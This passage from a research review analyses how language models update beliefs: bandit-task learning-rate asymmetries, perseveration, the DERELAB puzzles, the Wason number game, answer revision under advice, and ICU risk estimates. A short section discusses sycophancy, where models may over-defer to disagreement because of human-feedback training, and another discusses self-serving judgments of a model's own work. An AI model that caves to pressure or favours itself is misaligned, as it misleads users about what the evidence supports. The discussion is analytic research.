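This analysis could also miss ordinary confirmation bias. A model with that bias would give extra weight to wins on the machine it already preferred and to losses on the other machine. Because the other player used both machines equally often, these distortions would roughly cancel when the analysis grouped all wins together and all losses together. The model's own plays would still show a gap between the weight given to wins and to losses, since it mostly played the machine it preferred. The result therefore does not establish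 that the model treated its own choices differently from someone else's. A better analysis would also separate the other player's results by which machine the model preferred at the time.

### An unbiased learner that looks biased

Outside language models, learning rates generally show the same asymmetry across contexts and species, according to *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, which infers from this that people do not take in new information objectively. Godara (2025) disputes this inference in *Bias or Optimality?*, showing that a perfectly unbiased learner can produce the same fitted rates.

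Godara's unbiased learner applies Bayes' rule to each machine, starting with no idea how often it pays. If a machine has paid *s* times in *t* plays, the learner puts the chance of a payout at (*s*+1)/(*t*+2). One more win raises this to (*s*+2)/(*t*+3), which can be rewritten as

$$\frac{s+2}{t+3} = \frac{s+1}{t+2} + \frac{1}{t+3}\left(1-\frac{s+1}{t+2}\right).$$

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1/(*t*+3), and the same calculation for a loss gives the same rate. For example, after three wins in four plays the estimate is 4/6, or 66.7%. A win raises it to 71.4% and a loss lowers it to 57.1%. The learner corrects one-seventh of the error in both cases, so the loss moves the estimate twice as far only because its error is twice as large.

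The learning rate is the same for good and bad outcomes, but it falls with each outcome the learner sees. It is 1/3 for the first outcome, 1/4 for the second, and 1/27 for the 25th. This is why, in the earlier coin example, one more head justified a large change after two tosses and a tiny one after forty.

Godara simulated such learners in a game that reveals the payouts of both machines, then fitted the usual rule, which keeps learning rates constant. The fitted rates showed two biases that the learners did not have. One was a "positivity bias", a higher rate for good outcomes than for bad ones on the chosen machine. The other was a "confirmation bias", which combines that pattern with a higher rate for bad outcomes than for good ones on the unchosen machine.

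The explanation lies in how often a learner switches machines. Suppose both machines pay with the same probability *p*. Luck will still make one of them look better. Godara's equations imply that the average squared gap between the two estimates, *D*, changes as follows:

$$D_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)^2 D_t + 2p(1-p)\,\alpha_t^2.$$

The last term is the effect of luck, which pushes the estimates apart, while the other term shrinks the existing gap. If both machines pay half the time, the Bayesian learner's typical gap (the square root of *D*) is 25 percentage points after two outcomes from each machine and still 13 points after 24. By then, one more outcome moves an estimate of 50% by less than 2 points. The machine that is ahead usually stays ahead, so the learner rarely switches.

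If the learning rate instead stayed at 0.2, each outcome would move an estimate of 50% by 10 points even late in the game, and the lead would change more often. A rule with constant rates can still reproduce infrequent switching if it gives more weight to wins on the chosen machine and to losses on the unchosen one, because that keeps the chosen machine ahead. Lowering both rates would also make late switching rarer, but would make early learning too slow. The fitting procedure therefore produces unequal rates even though the learner weighed every outcome fairly.

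Godara also fitted models to choices that people had made in an earlier experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. On a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the Bayesian model averaged 22.1 and a model with confirmation bias averaged 23.3. Without the penalty, the biased model fitted the choices more closely. Godara suggests that people may combine some bias with a falling learning rate, and does not conclude that they are Bayesian.

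### Learners that repeat their choices

A habit of repeating earlier choices can produce the same illusion. Katahira showed this in 2018 with simulated learners, and Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested the idea on people. They had 143 people play each of two versions of the game. The usual analysis found unequal learning rates, but the inequality disappeared once the model included a tendency to repeat choices whatever their outcomes. The model had to let this tendency build up over several past choices, because some of the apparent bias remained when only the latest choice counted.

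The correction does not always remove the asymmetry. In one of two older datasets that Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed, people learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones after the correction.

Even fitting a model that includes repetition can produce a false bias. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) simulated players who learned evenly but tended to repeat their choices. In one common version of the task, the false bias persisted until a simulated player had made about 7,000 choices, whereas the experiments they examined usually had 200 to 400. They therefore compared the bias in real data with the amount that repetition alone would produce. Of ten published experiments on people, including those from which Schubert and colleagues took their tasks, five still showed a significant difference between the learning rates, as did the pooled data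 (p < 0.001). Vidal-Perez and colleagues conclude that some of the asymmetry in people is probably real, but that individual experiments are less reliable than they seemed.

### How far the objection reaches

Godara analysed only games that reveal both payouts and did not study language models, so applying the argument to Claude-1.2 is an inference. It requires little extrapolation for the reversal between chosen and unchosen machines, because that result came from the same kind of game and the same kind of fit. Schubert and colleagues showed that two constant learning rates explained the model's choices better than one, but they did not test rules with changing learning rates or a tendency to repeat choices.

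Their own simulations strengthen the objection. They trained small neural networks to earn as much as possible in these games, a method that tends to produce approximately Bayesian learners. The networks earned more than either people or Claude-1.2, and their fitted learning rates showed all three patterns: optimism about the chosen machine, the reverse for the unchosen one, and no asymmetry when someone else played. In the game that revealed both payouts, the networks' asymmetry was larger than Claude-1.2's.

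Schubert and colleagues took this as evidence that asymmetric updating can be rational. Godara's result suggests that the networks may have updated symmetrically, at a rate that fell over time, and that the analysis made this look like an asymmetry. The same could be true of Claude-1.2. Neither reading is certain, because a network can play almost as well as a Bayesian without doing the same calculations.

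The fitted learning rate for wins in the four-casino game was 0.86, while a Bayesian learner never uses a rate above 1/3. This is some evidence against the Bayesian reading, but it is not conclusive, because a fitted constant rate can fall outside the range of rates the learner actually used. Fitting the same rule to simulated Bayesian players in that exact game would show how large a false gap to expect.

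The finding about the other player is harder to assess, because Godara's analysis includes no trials in which another player chose. A Bayesian learner gives an outcome the same weight whoever played the machine, so a real difference would count against the Bayesian explanation. But the near-Bayesian networks showed the same apparent difference, which suggests that it could come from the way the data were analysed. A habit of repeating one's own choices might also explain it, because the habit affects only one's own plays, and the other player's evenly divided choices would not favour either machine.

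Godara proposes a test that could distinguish between the explanations by introducing a new machine after the game and seeing whether the player prefers it to a familiar one. Language models would be easy to test this way because the prompt can state the new machine's odds. Suppose a familiar machine has paid 50 cents on six of 24 plays, and the new one pays 50 cents half the time, an average of 25 cents. A Bayesian learner values the familiar machine at about 13 cents and should switch, while a learner with the rates fitted to Claude-1.2 values it at around 39 cents and should stay. The experimenter should also ask the model to estimate each machine's payout, because habit could make it stay too.

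### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the two-rate analysis on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets, X and Y, in search of gold. They fitted only one learning rate, so they could not detect an asymmetry, but they found that the models had a very strong tendency to repeat their choices.

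When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, a model had no good reason to stay on one. But at the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of these runs, the model chose the same planet on at least four-fifths of trials. Sugawara and Katahira's results suggest that an analysis with separate learning rates for wins and losses would probably find an asymmetry in such choices, whether or not the models learned unequally from the two. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they choose.

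Other experiments suggest that the behaviour depends on the task and the training. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models' choices matched those of a player guided by recent outcomes in 78% to 91% of decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Bayesian learning, which would give old and new outcomes equal weight in a game with fixed odds. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training on such games increased models' earnings, largely by making them better at exploiting options that already looked good. A model may therefore rarely switch options because its training rewarded it for staying with one.

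Repetition can also make an arbitrary first choice look like a preference. The models in the planet game almost always started with X, and when the two planets paid equally, early wins on X made them more likely to stay there. In an experiment on loyalty, a model might likewise start with the product listed first in the prompt and keep choosing it after it failed. If that product always came from the model's maker, the result would look like favouritism. Wang and colleagues recommend systematically varying the prompt to measure such position effects, and an experiment on loyalty would need to vary the order of the products.

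## How models revise a first answer

In a slot-machine game, a habit of repeating choices can look like biased learning. A similar confusion arises when a model answers a question, receives new evidence and answers again. It may keep its first answer because it underweights the evidence against it, or simply because it has already given that answer. Two lines of research seem to find errors in opposite directions. In one, models keep conclusions that the evidence has refuted. In the other, they give contradiction more than twice the weight it deserves. The models have no stake in the answers in either case, since the questions concern invented objects, number puzzles and the latitudes of cities.

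### Conclusions that outlast the evidence

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on puzzles that a program generates from simple rules. A model might read that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then have to answer whether the Zibber is made of titanium. It should answer yes, then switch to no if the next message says that the Zibber is an exception to the rule. The objects have nonsense names so that models cannot rely on remembered facts, and the program works out the correct answer after every message.

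The "default reasoning" puzzles chain together general rules of this kind, and some add two experts who disagree, one more reliable than the other. In the "inheritance" puzzles, a property passes from a category to its subcategories unless something blocks it.

Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias using messages that arrived when the model's last answer was yes. They compared the model's accuracy after messages that supported that answer with its accuracy after messages that defeated it, and called the difference the bias gap.

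| Model | Default: supported | Default: defeated | Inheritance: supported | Inheritance: defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 95.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 89.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 97.6% | 30.7% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.3% | 90.8% |

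The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type. For one of the 17, Qwen3-32B with reasoning, tested on the default puzzles, the gap was less than one point, which is too small to matter much. Most of the other significant gaps were far larger.

### Keeping an answer without weighing it

The bias gap is an imperfect measure of confirmation bias. The model has already answered yes when either kind of message arrives, so keeping that answer is correct after one kind and wrong after the other. A model that ignored every message and kept its answer would score 100% on one kind and 0% on the other, the largest possible gap, without favouring any evidence. A general preference for the word "yes" would produce much the same gap.

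Even a model that weighs both kinds of evidence equally can score worse after opposing evidence than after supporting evidence. Suppose it is 80% confident of yes and gives all evidence half weight. After opposing evidence with a strength of 10 to 1, its confidence should fall to 28.6% and its answer should change to no, but its confidence falls only to 55.8% and it still answers yes. After supporting evidence of the same strength, its confidence rises to 92.7% instead of 97.6%, but yes is still the correct answer. The model under-reacts equally in both cases, but a score based on its yes-or-no answers counts only the first as an error.

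Pure repetition cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-5.1 revised most of its defeated answers in the inheritance puzzles. Something about the default puzzles made revision harder, and the models' answers to a second question may help explain why. After each message in the default puzzles, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether it strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating messages as weakening, but gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

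Sadhu and colleagues conclude that these models recognise the force of the evidence but fail to act on it. A more charitable reading is that the models had not adopted the puzzle's rule that an exception overturns the conclusion. Without that rule, a model could sensibly give both answers, because in ordinary speech a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it.

The order of the questions also affected the labels. Models normally answered first and then labelled the message. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling defeating messages fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Much of the apparent understanding had depended on answering first. The six did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the two most striking cases, so it is unclear how far this applies to them.

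In the new order, the bias gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five models. One Gemma 4 model went from no gap in the original order to a gap of 25.9 points.

Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably remove the gap. Qwen3-32B's gap on the default puzzles fell from 67 points to less than one when it reasoned first, but GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a gap of 67 points.

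### Looking for a counterexample

The DERELAB puzzles give models the evidence, but in the number game run by Jhaveri and colleagues, models had to search for it by proposing triples.

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the game from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. They compared how often a model proposed a triple that its current guess ruled out with how often it proposed one that fitted the guess. In Wason's experiment, people whose first announced rule was correct proposed 1.79 ruled-out triples for every fitting one, while those whose first rule was wrong proposed 0.24. Without special instructions, the models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found the hidden rule within 45 turns in 6% to 73% of games.

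Reasoning had a different effect here. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but lowered its ratio of attempted refutations to confirming tests from 0.50 to 0.14, or about one to seven. The two smaller Qwen3 models also favored confirming tests more when they reasoned. A remedy that helps a model accept a refutation may therefore not make it look for one.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions psychologists had developed for people. Under "think in opposites", the player picks a property of the last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property. Under "dual goal", the player looks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the two instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Among the five that did not, thinking in opposites raised success slightly and the dual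 goal lowered it slightly.

The instructions may also help in ways other than reducing confirmation bias. Telling QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to think in opposites raised its success rate from 50% to 59%, but its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. More varied tests could help even if the model doesn't attempt more refutations.

The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed while thinking in opposites. Both improved at a different game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also got better at correcting its mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 33% before the training. The larger model's gain was not statistically significant. The models were challenged only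 when they were wrong, so this test could not show whether the training had also made them quicker to abandon correct answers.

### Advice from a model that did not exist

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates attachment to an answer from the weighing of new evidence. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

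In the first turn, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees. In the second turn, it chose again after reading advice attributed to another language model. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left the model's first answer in the conversation or erased it by replacing it with "xx", which they could not do to a person's memory of an answer.

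Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions. The researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. This measure may differ from a confidence percentage that a model writes in its answer.

Averaged over all three kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the first answer was visible, the model changed it only after opposing advice, in 39.2% of those cases. When the first answer was hidden, the model changed it in 85.0% of cases after opposing advice.

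When the models received no advice, the only difference between cases was whether they could see their first answer. Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer in these cases, while GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its visible answers and 35.2% of its hidden ones. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma showed choice-supportive bias, since seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points even though the answer contained no new information.

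### Too much weight on contradiction

For an adviser who is right 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 7 to 3. A model that is 80% confident in its answer should therefore fall to 63.2% if the adviser disagrees and rise to 90.3% if the adviser agrees. Kumaran and colleagues divided each observed change in confidence by the change Bayes' rule prescribes. With the first answer hidden, the average ratio for Gemma 3 12B was 2.58 after opposing advice and 1.095 after supporting advice. The ratios were 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o, and 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma 3 27B. On average, all three models overreacted more to opposing advice than to supporting advice, whereas a model with confirmation bias would have given more weight to supporting advice.

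These ratios compare changes in percentage points, so they depend on how far confidence can move in each direction. At 80% confidence, supporting advice can add at most 20 points. If the correct rise under Bayes' rule is 10.3 points, the ratio for supporting advice cannot exceed 1.94, while the ratio for opposing advice could reach 4.75. In this example, a model that over-reacted equally in both directions, with an evidence weight of about 2.3 on the log-odds scale, would have ratios of 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.60 for supporting advice. The limited room for confidence to rise therefore probably explains part of the asymmetry, though perhaps not all of it.

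The case for over-reaction to contradiction also has support that is independent of these ratios. Kumaran and colleagues measured the initial confidence at which Gemma 3 12B, with its first answer hidden, was equally likely to change or keep that answer. Under Bayes' rule, opposing advice should reverse an answer only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence at which Bayes' rule reverses the answer | Confidence at which the model did |
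|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet the model usually followed such an adviser when its own confidence was below 77%. Some of that switching would have happened anyway, because asking a question twice can change the answer. Repeated asking is a less plausible explanation for the second row, because moving from 92% to 50% confidence takes a log-odds shift six times as large as 60%-accurate advice justifies.

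### Deference as an explanation

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the over-reaction may come from training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model. Such training can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what people say or seem to want. If raters prefer a model that gives way when challenged, the model may learn to treat disagreement as a reason to change its answer.

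The researchers doubt that sycophancy is the full explanation. It should exaggerate the effect of agreement as well as disagreement, but they found little exaggeration for agreement. However, agreement had little room to have an exaggerated effect, which weakens this argument. They also point out that the model resisted advice when it was confident or could see its first answer, which simple deference does not predict.

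The biology experiment by Igoe and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. Models over-reacted there too, even though the evidence was laboratory results and there was no adviser to defer to. A general tendency to update too much could explain some of the response to opposing advice, with sycophancy adding to it. Kumaran and colleagues propose testing models not trained on human feedback. Attributing the same information in turn to a user, another model and a measuring instrument would also help, since sycophancy should have less effect when the source is not a person.

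Over-reaction to contradiction can make a model look modest. Suppose a model is 80% confident that it is reliable and 20% confident that a rival is, and it gives double weight to evidence that contradicts its current view. A critical report about itself with a strength of 3 to 1 lowers its self-confidence to 30.8%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 57.1%. A favourable report of the same strength about the rival raises its confidence in the rival to 69.2%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 42.9%. The model now rates the rival well above itself, even though it treated evidence about both systems the same way.

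### Why the findings can both be right

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether models gave the right answer after receiving a new fact, with their earlier answers still in the conversation. The ratios of 2.58 and 1.095 measure how far confidence moved after advice when the earlier answer was hidden. A model can respond too strongly to contradiction and still fail to change its answer if seeing its earlier answer has made it confident enough.

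Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and seeing that answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.73. If the model then correctly weighs opposing evidence of 3 to 1, its confidence falls to 69.8%. A model with confirmation bias that starts at 80% and gives the same evidence half weight also ends at 69.8%. When no new evidence arrives, however, attachment to the answer raises confidence from 80% to 87.4%, while confirmation bias leaves it at 80%. Kumaran and colleagues included a condition with no new evidence, but DERELAB has no equivalent.

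The balance between the two effects varied by model. The table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Hidden, no advice | Visible, no advice | Hidden, opposing advice | Visible, opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.1 | +21.0 | −30.0 | +8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.9 | +14.4 | −33.8 | +0.7 |
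| GPT-4o | −15.4 | +13.6 | −31.2 | −25.0 |

When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer, it ended up too confident after contradiction, even though the advice had twice its proper effect. Kumaran and colleagues found this by subtracting the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. The final confidence alone would suggest that the model had dismissed the advice. For Gemma 3 27B, the two errors almost cancelled, so the final confidence alone would make it look nearly unbiased.

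Attachment to earlier answers may therefore explain much of the DERELAB gap. Removing those answers from the conversation would test this. Biased weighing of evidence would be an unlikely cause if the gap disappeared, but confirmation bias and general under-reaction would both still be possible if it remained.

The studies also gave models different kinds of evidence, either a statement that an object is an exception to a rule or an adviser's opinion, and models may handle the two differently. The studies have no models in common, and those that Kumaran and colleagues tested are now old. Kumaran and colleagues do not claim that models never show confirmation bias. When the first answer was visible, confidence after supporting advice was mostly above 90%, which left little room to detect any extra weight given to agreement.

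A model can also give later information less weight because of the order of the evidence, even when it hasn't given an earlier answer. Igoe and colleagues trained a model that outputs a single probability after reading all the results, so no earlier answer could influence it. It still gave earlier results more weight, though the effect was small, changing the odds by a factor of about 1.26.

### When another model wrote the answer

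Kumaran and colleagues considered three explanations for why the model tends to keep an answer it can see. One was that it copies the answer without rereading the question. To test this, they asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and they sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying.

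Text in the prompt might also outweigh what a model remembers from training. To control for this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the prompt along with the visible first answer. The model still changed fewer visible answers (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%).

In the third control, the prompt said that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The model was no longer more likely to keep an answer it could see. It changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

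If the model were treating the visible answer as evidence, we would expect the reverse. Its own answer comes from knowledge it can use again, so seeing that answer should add almost nothing, while another model's answer might draw on different knowledge and deserve some weight. Models that reason at length are an exception, because an earlier answer may preserve the result of reasoning that is no longer visible. This may partly explain why OpenAI's o1-preview also changed fewer visible answers than hidden ones (18.1% against 42.6%). It is a poor explanation for Gemma 3 12B, which answered with a single letter.

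However, besides changing the author, the control prompt said that the other model's accuracy was "unknown", a warning that never accompanied the model's own answers. That warning may explain some of the difference. A cleaner comparison would state the same accuracy for both authors. Even so, the effect disappeared completely, which is good evidence that attribution matters.

### Authorship without self-interest

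An effect of authorship is not a self-serving asymmetry, although it sounds like one. A latitude of 16.8 degrees is no better for Gemma than one of 25.3, so its only possible stake is in having been right the first time.

GPT-4o's behaviour counts against the explanation that it keeps its answers to protect its record. It almost never changed a visible answer without advice, but it changed 83.8% of visible answers when an adviser disagreed. That is close to the 87.9% it changed when an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden. A model defending its reputation should resist most when someone challenges it. Kumaran and colleagues favour a drive for self-consistency as the explanation, and suggest that the model may use its earlier choice as a stand-in for the evidence behind it.

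Making a choice can also affect how a model describes the options afterwards. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had 19 models choose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, and then interpret the neutral ones. Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or evenly, and all of them described the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably. The bias grew when the prompt presented the model as having more control over the decision, which is consistent with the bias coming from having made the choice.

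This is weaker evidence of attachment than the latitude experiment, because a model presumably picks the candidate it considers better and may read that candidate's ambiguous traits favorably for the same reason. To separate attachment from prior opinion, Zhuang and colleagues would need to assign some choices at random and tell the model that it had made them.

Authorship and interest make different predictions when a model's earlier statement was unflattering. Suppose a model has said, with 80% confidence, either that its own translation is better than a rival's or that it is worse. It then receives evidence of 3 to 1 against whatever it said. If attachment to its own statements has the strength assumed earlier, and self-interest would have the same strength, the remaining confidence in the first statement would be:

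| First statement | Attachment to own statements | Self-interest only |
|---|---|---|
| "My translation is better" | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| "My translation is worse" | 69.8% | 57.1% |

Only the second row distinguishes between the explanations. A model that sticks equally to praise and criticism of itself is being consistent, while sticking only to the praise is a self-serving asymmetry. Since models may rarely say unprompted that their own work is worse, the experimenter would have to plant some of the first statements, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the even numbers.

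The usual way of measuring an update can create attachment to the first estimate. An experimenter typically asks for a probability, presents the evidence and asks again in the same conversation, so the model sees its first estimate when it gives the second. If the first estimate was favorable to the model, attachment to it will look like resistance to criticism. Asking for the first estimate in a separate conversation avoids the problem.

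## Intensive-care risk estimates after good and bad news

A model may also over-react to evidence simply because it is bad news. In the most direct test so far, Zeng and Zhang had a model estimate how likely a patient was to need a breathing machine, then showed it new measurements in which the patient had become worse or better. On average, the model reacted more strongly to deterioration. Self-interest cannot explain this result because the model had no stake in the patient, but calling it negativity bias assumes that the good and bad news were equally strong.

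### The patients and the invented measurements

Zeng and Zhang used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Half later went onto invasive ventilation. The researchers paired each of them with a patient of the same sex and similar age who had started in the same care unit and did not need ventilation. They summarised each patient's condition at up to four points in the first 24 hours, always before any ventilation began. At each point Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated the chance that the patient would need ventilation within the next 24 hours. It answered without writing out any reasoning.

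For the main test, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's earlier measurements and the model's previous assessment fixed, and invented the new measurements. In the worsening versions, the patient breathed faster, had less oxygen in the blood and needed more supplementary oxygen. In the improving versions, the same three measurements changed by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Zeng and Zhang gave the model every version of 4,545 cases.

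| Strength | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Extra oxygen | Risk after worsening | Risk after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 litre/min | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 litres/min | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 litres/min | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Asking again did not by itself make the model raise its estimate. The estimate never changed when the prompt said that no new measurements were available, and it stayed the same in 97% of cases when the prompt repeated the old measurements. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) studied a preference for answering "no" to yes-or-no questions. That preference cannot explain the gap either, because this model answered with a percentage.

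### Correcting for headroom

A patient whose risk starts at 20% has 80 points of room to rise and only 20 to fall. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available in its direction:

$$\text{corrected asymmetry} = \frac{\text{rise after worsening}}{100-\text{prior}} - \frac{\text{fall after improvement}}{\text{prior}}.$$

From an estimate of 20%, a rise of 40 points and a fall of 10 are each half of the largest possible change in that direction, so the corrected asymmetry is zero. A positive score means a stronger response to bad news.

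The average score was 0.158 for strong evidence, 0.061 for moderate evidence and −0.030 for subtle evidence. The negative score means the model responded slightly more strongly to good news. With strong evidence, the model used more of the available room after bad news in 67% of cases and after good news in 27%.

Even with this correction, if good and bad news have the same likelihood ratio, a perfect Bayesian reasoner scores zero only when its prior is 50%.

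| Prior | Correct score, evidence of 3 to 1 | Correct score, evidence of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.330 | −0.235 |
| 40% | −0.101 | −0.061 |
| 60% | +0.101 | +0.061 |
| 80% | +0.330 | +0.235 |

The slight reversal for subtle evidence may therefore come from the correction. If most of the priors were below 50%, a fair reasoner would also have scored below zero, perhaps even below −0.030.

Zeng and Zhang also split the cases into four groups by prior. From the lowest priors to the highest, the scores for strong evidence were 0.324, 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067. They take these positive scores as evidence that floor and ceiling effects do not explain the asymmetry. This is convincing for the lowest group, where a fair reasoner should score below zero, but not for the highest. If patients in the highest group started at around 80%, a fair reasoner would score 0.235 on evidence of 10 to 1, and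 a score of 0.067 would mean that the model had responded more to good news than to bad.

The model may therefore have over-reacted to bad news when its risk estimate was low and to good news when its estimate was high. That would be an over-reaction to contradictory evidence, which Kumaran and colleagues found in other models, rather than a negativity bias. Confirmation bias fits poorly because it should make a model with a low risk estimate respond more to good news.

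### What log odds would add

Measuring the shifts in log odds would remove the need for a headroom correction. If every patient had started at 40%, which roughly reproduces the three corrected scores, strong worsening would have multiplied the odds by 8.6 and strong improvement would have divided them by 3.9. Subtle worsening would also have had a larger effect than subtle improvement, multiplying the odds by 1.9 where improvement divided them by 1.7, although the headroom score for subtle evidence is slightly negative with that starting estimate.

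The answer depends on the starting estimate, however. From 30%, the same average shifts under strong evidence would multiply the odds by 7.1 after worsening and divide them by 9.2 after improvement, so good news would have had the larger effect. Estimates for real patients started at many different levels, so answering the question requires the individual estimates. An analyst would also need a rule for estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, where the log odds are infinite.

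A log-odds analysis would still show only how far the model moved its risk estimates. One also needs the likelihood ratios to judge whether it moved them too far.

### Equal changes in measurements are not equal evidence

The improving measurements were "matched" to the worsening ones in size, but a change of the same size can matter much more in one direction than in the other. Suppose a patient breathes 18 times a minute, has an oxygen saturation of 97% and receives no extra oxygen. Strong worsening would bring the patient to 32 breaths a minute, 90% saturation and four litres of oxygen. Strong improvement cannot raise the saturation above 100% or reduce the extra oxygen below zero. Lowering the breathing rate by 14 would leave four breaths a minute, which is an emergency.

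Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements within physiological bounds, so when a patient had little room to improve, the good news was smaller than the bad. Large changes reach the bounds more often than small ones, which could explain why the asymmetry grew with the strength of the evidence. The bounds could also explain why the asymmetry was largest at low priors, since those patients were presumably the healthiest and had the least room to improve.

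Breathing rate has one good range with a bad range on either side, as do most qualities, according to Alves (2016) in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*. Zeng and Zhang's main test always counted slower breathing as improvement, but a rule they use elsewhere to check the model's revisions treats 12 to 20 breaths a minute as normal and movement away from that range as deterioration.

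The hospital records could better show how strong the evidence is. A researcher could count how often each kind of change occurred among patients who soon needed ventilation and among those who did not, then choose good and bad changes that are equally strong evidence, as measured by their likelihood ratios. Treatment also affects real changes, which would complicate the estimates, but this method would come closer to a fair match than using equal numbers of breaths.

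The wording of the question could also explain the results. Bad news always called for a higher percentage and good news for a lower one, so a model that raises numbers more readily than it lowers them would produce the same pattern. Asking for the chance that the patient would *avoid* ventilation would distinguish this tendency from a negativity bias. Bad news should still have the larger effect if the model has a negativity bias, but good news should have the larger effect if the model only raises numbers more readily. Coutts found a similar problem in people, who weighed "yes" and "no" hints differently even when the question was about dice.

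### One small model

Zeng and Zhang ran the directional test only on Qwen3-8B and only for ventilation. They also tested whether seeing its own previous assessment made a model less accurate. It did in all eight models they compared, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, raising the average error by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. That result doesn't show whether the other seven also respond more to bad news.

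Qwen3-8B was also a poor forecaster. Given one case that led to ventilation within a day and one that did not, it assigned the first a higher risk only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its reaction to vital signs may therefore be a poor guide to how a stronger model, or one that reasons first, would weigh them.

### Changing the prior while the evidence stays the same

In a separate experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current measurements the same and set the previous estimate in the prompt to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, leaving the rest of the previous assessment empty. Increasing the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average. In a second group of patients, where the estimate was the chance that they would need drugs to support their blood pressure, the same change raised it by 24.5 points.

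If the previous assessment summarised reliable information that the model could no longer see, it should have influenced the estimates more than it did. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 would raise a 10% prior to 25% and a 90% prior to 96.4%, leaving a gap of 71 percentage points. But Zeng and Zhang had invented the assessment, and a model that knew this should have ignored it. Telling the model that the assessment might be wrong or outdated slightly reduced its influence, but made the estimates a little less accurate.

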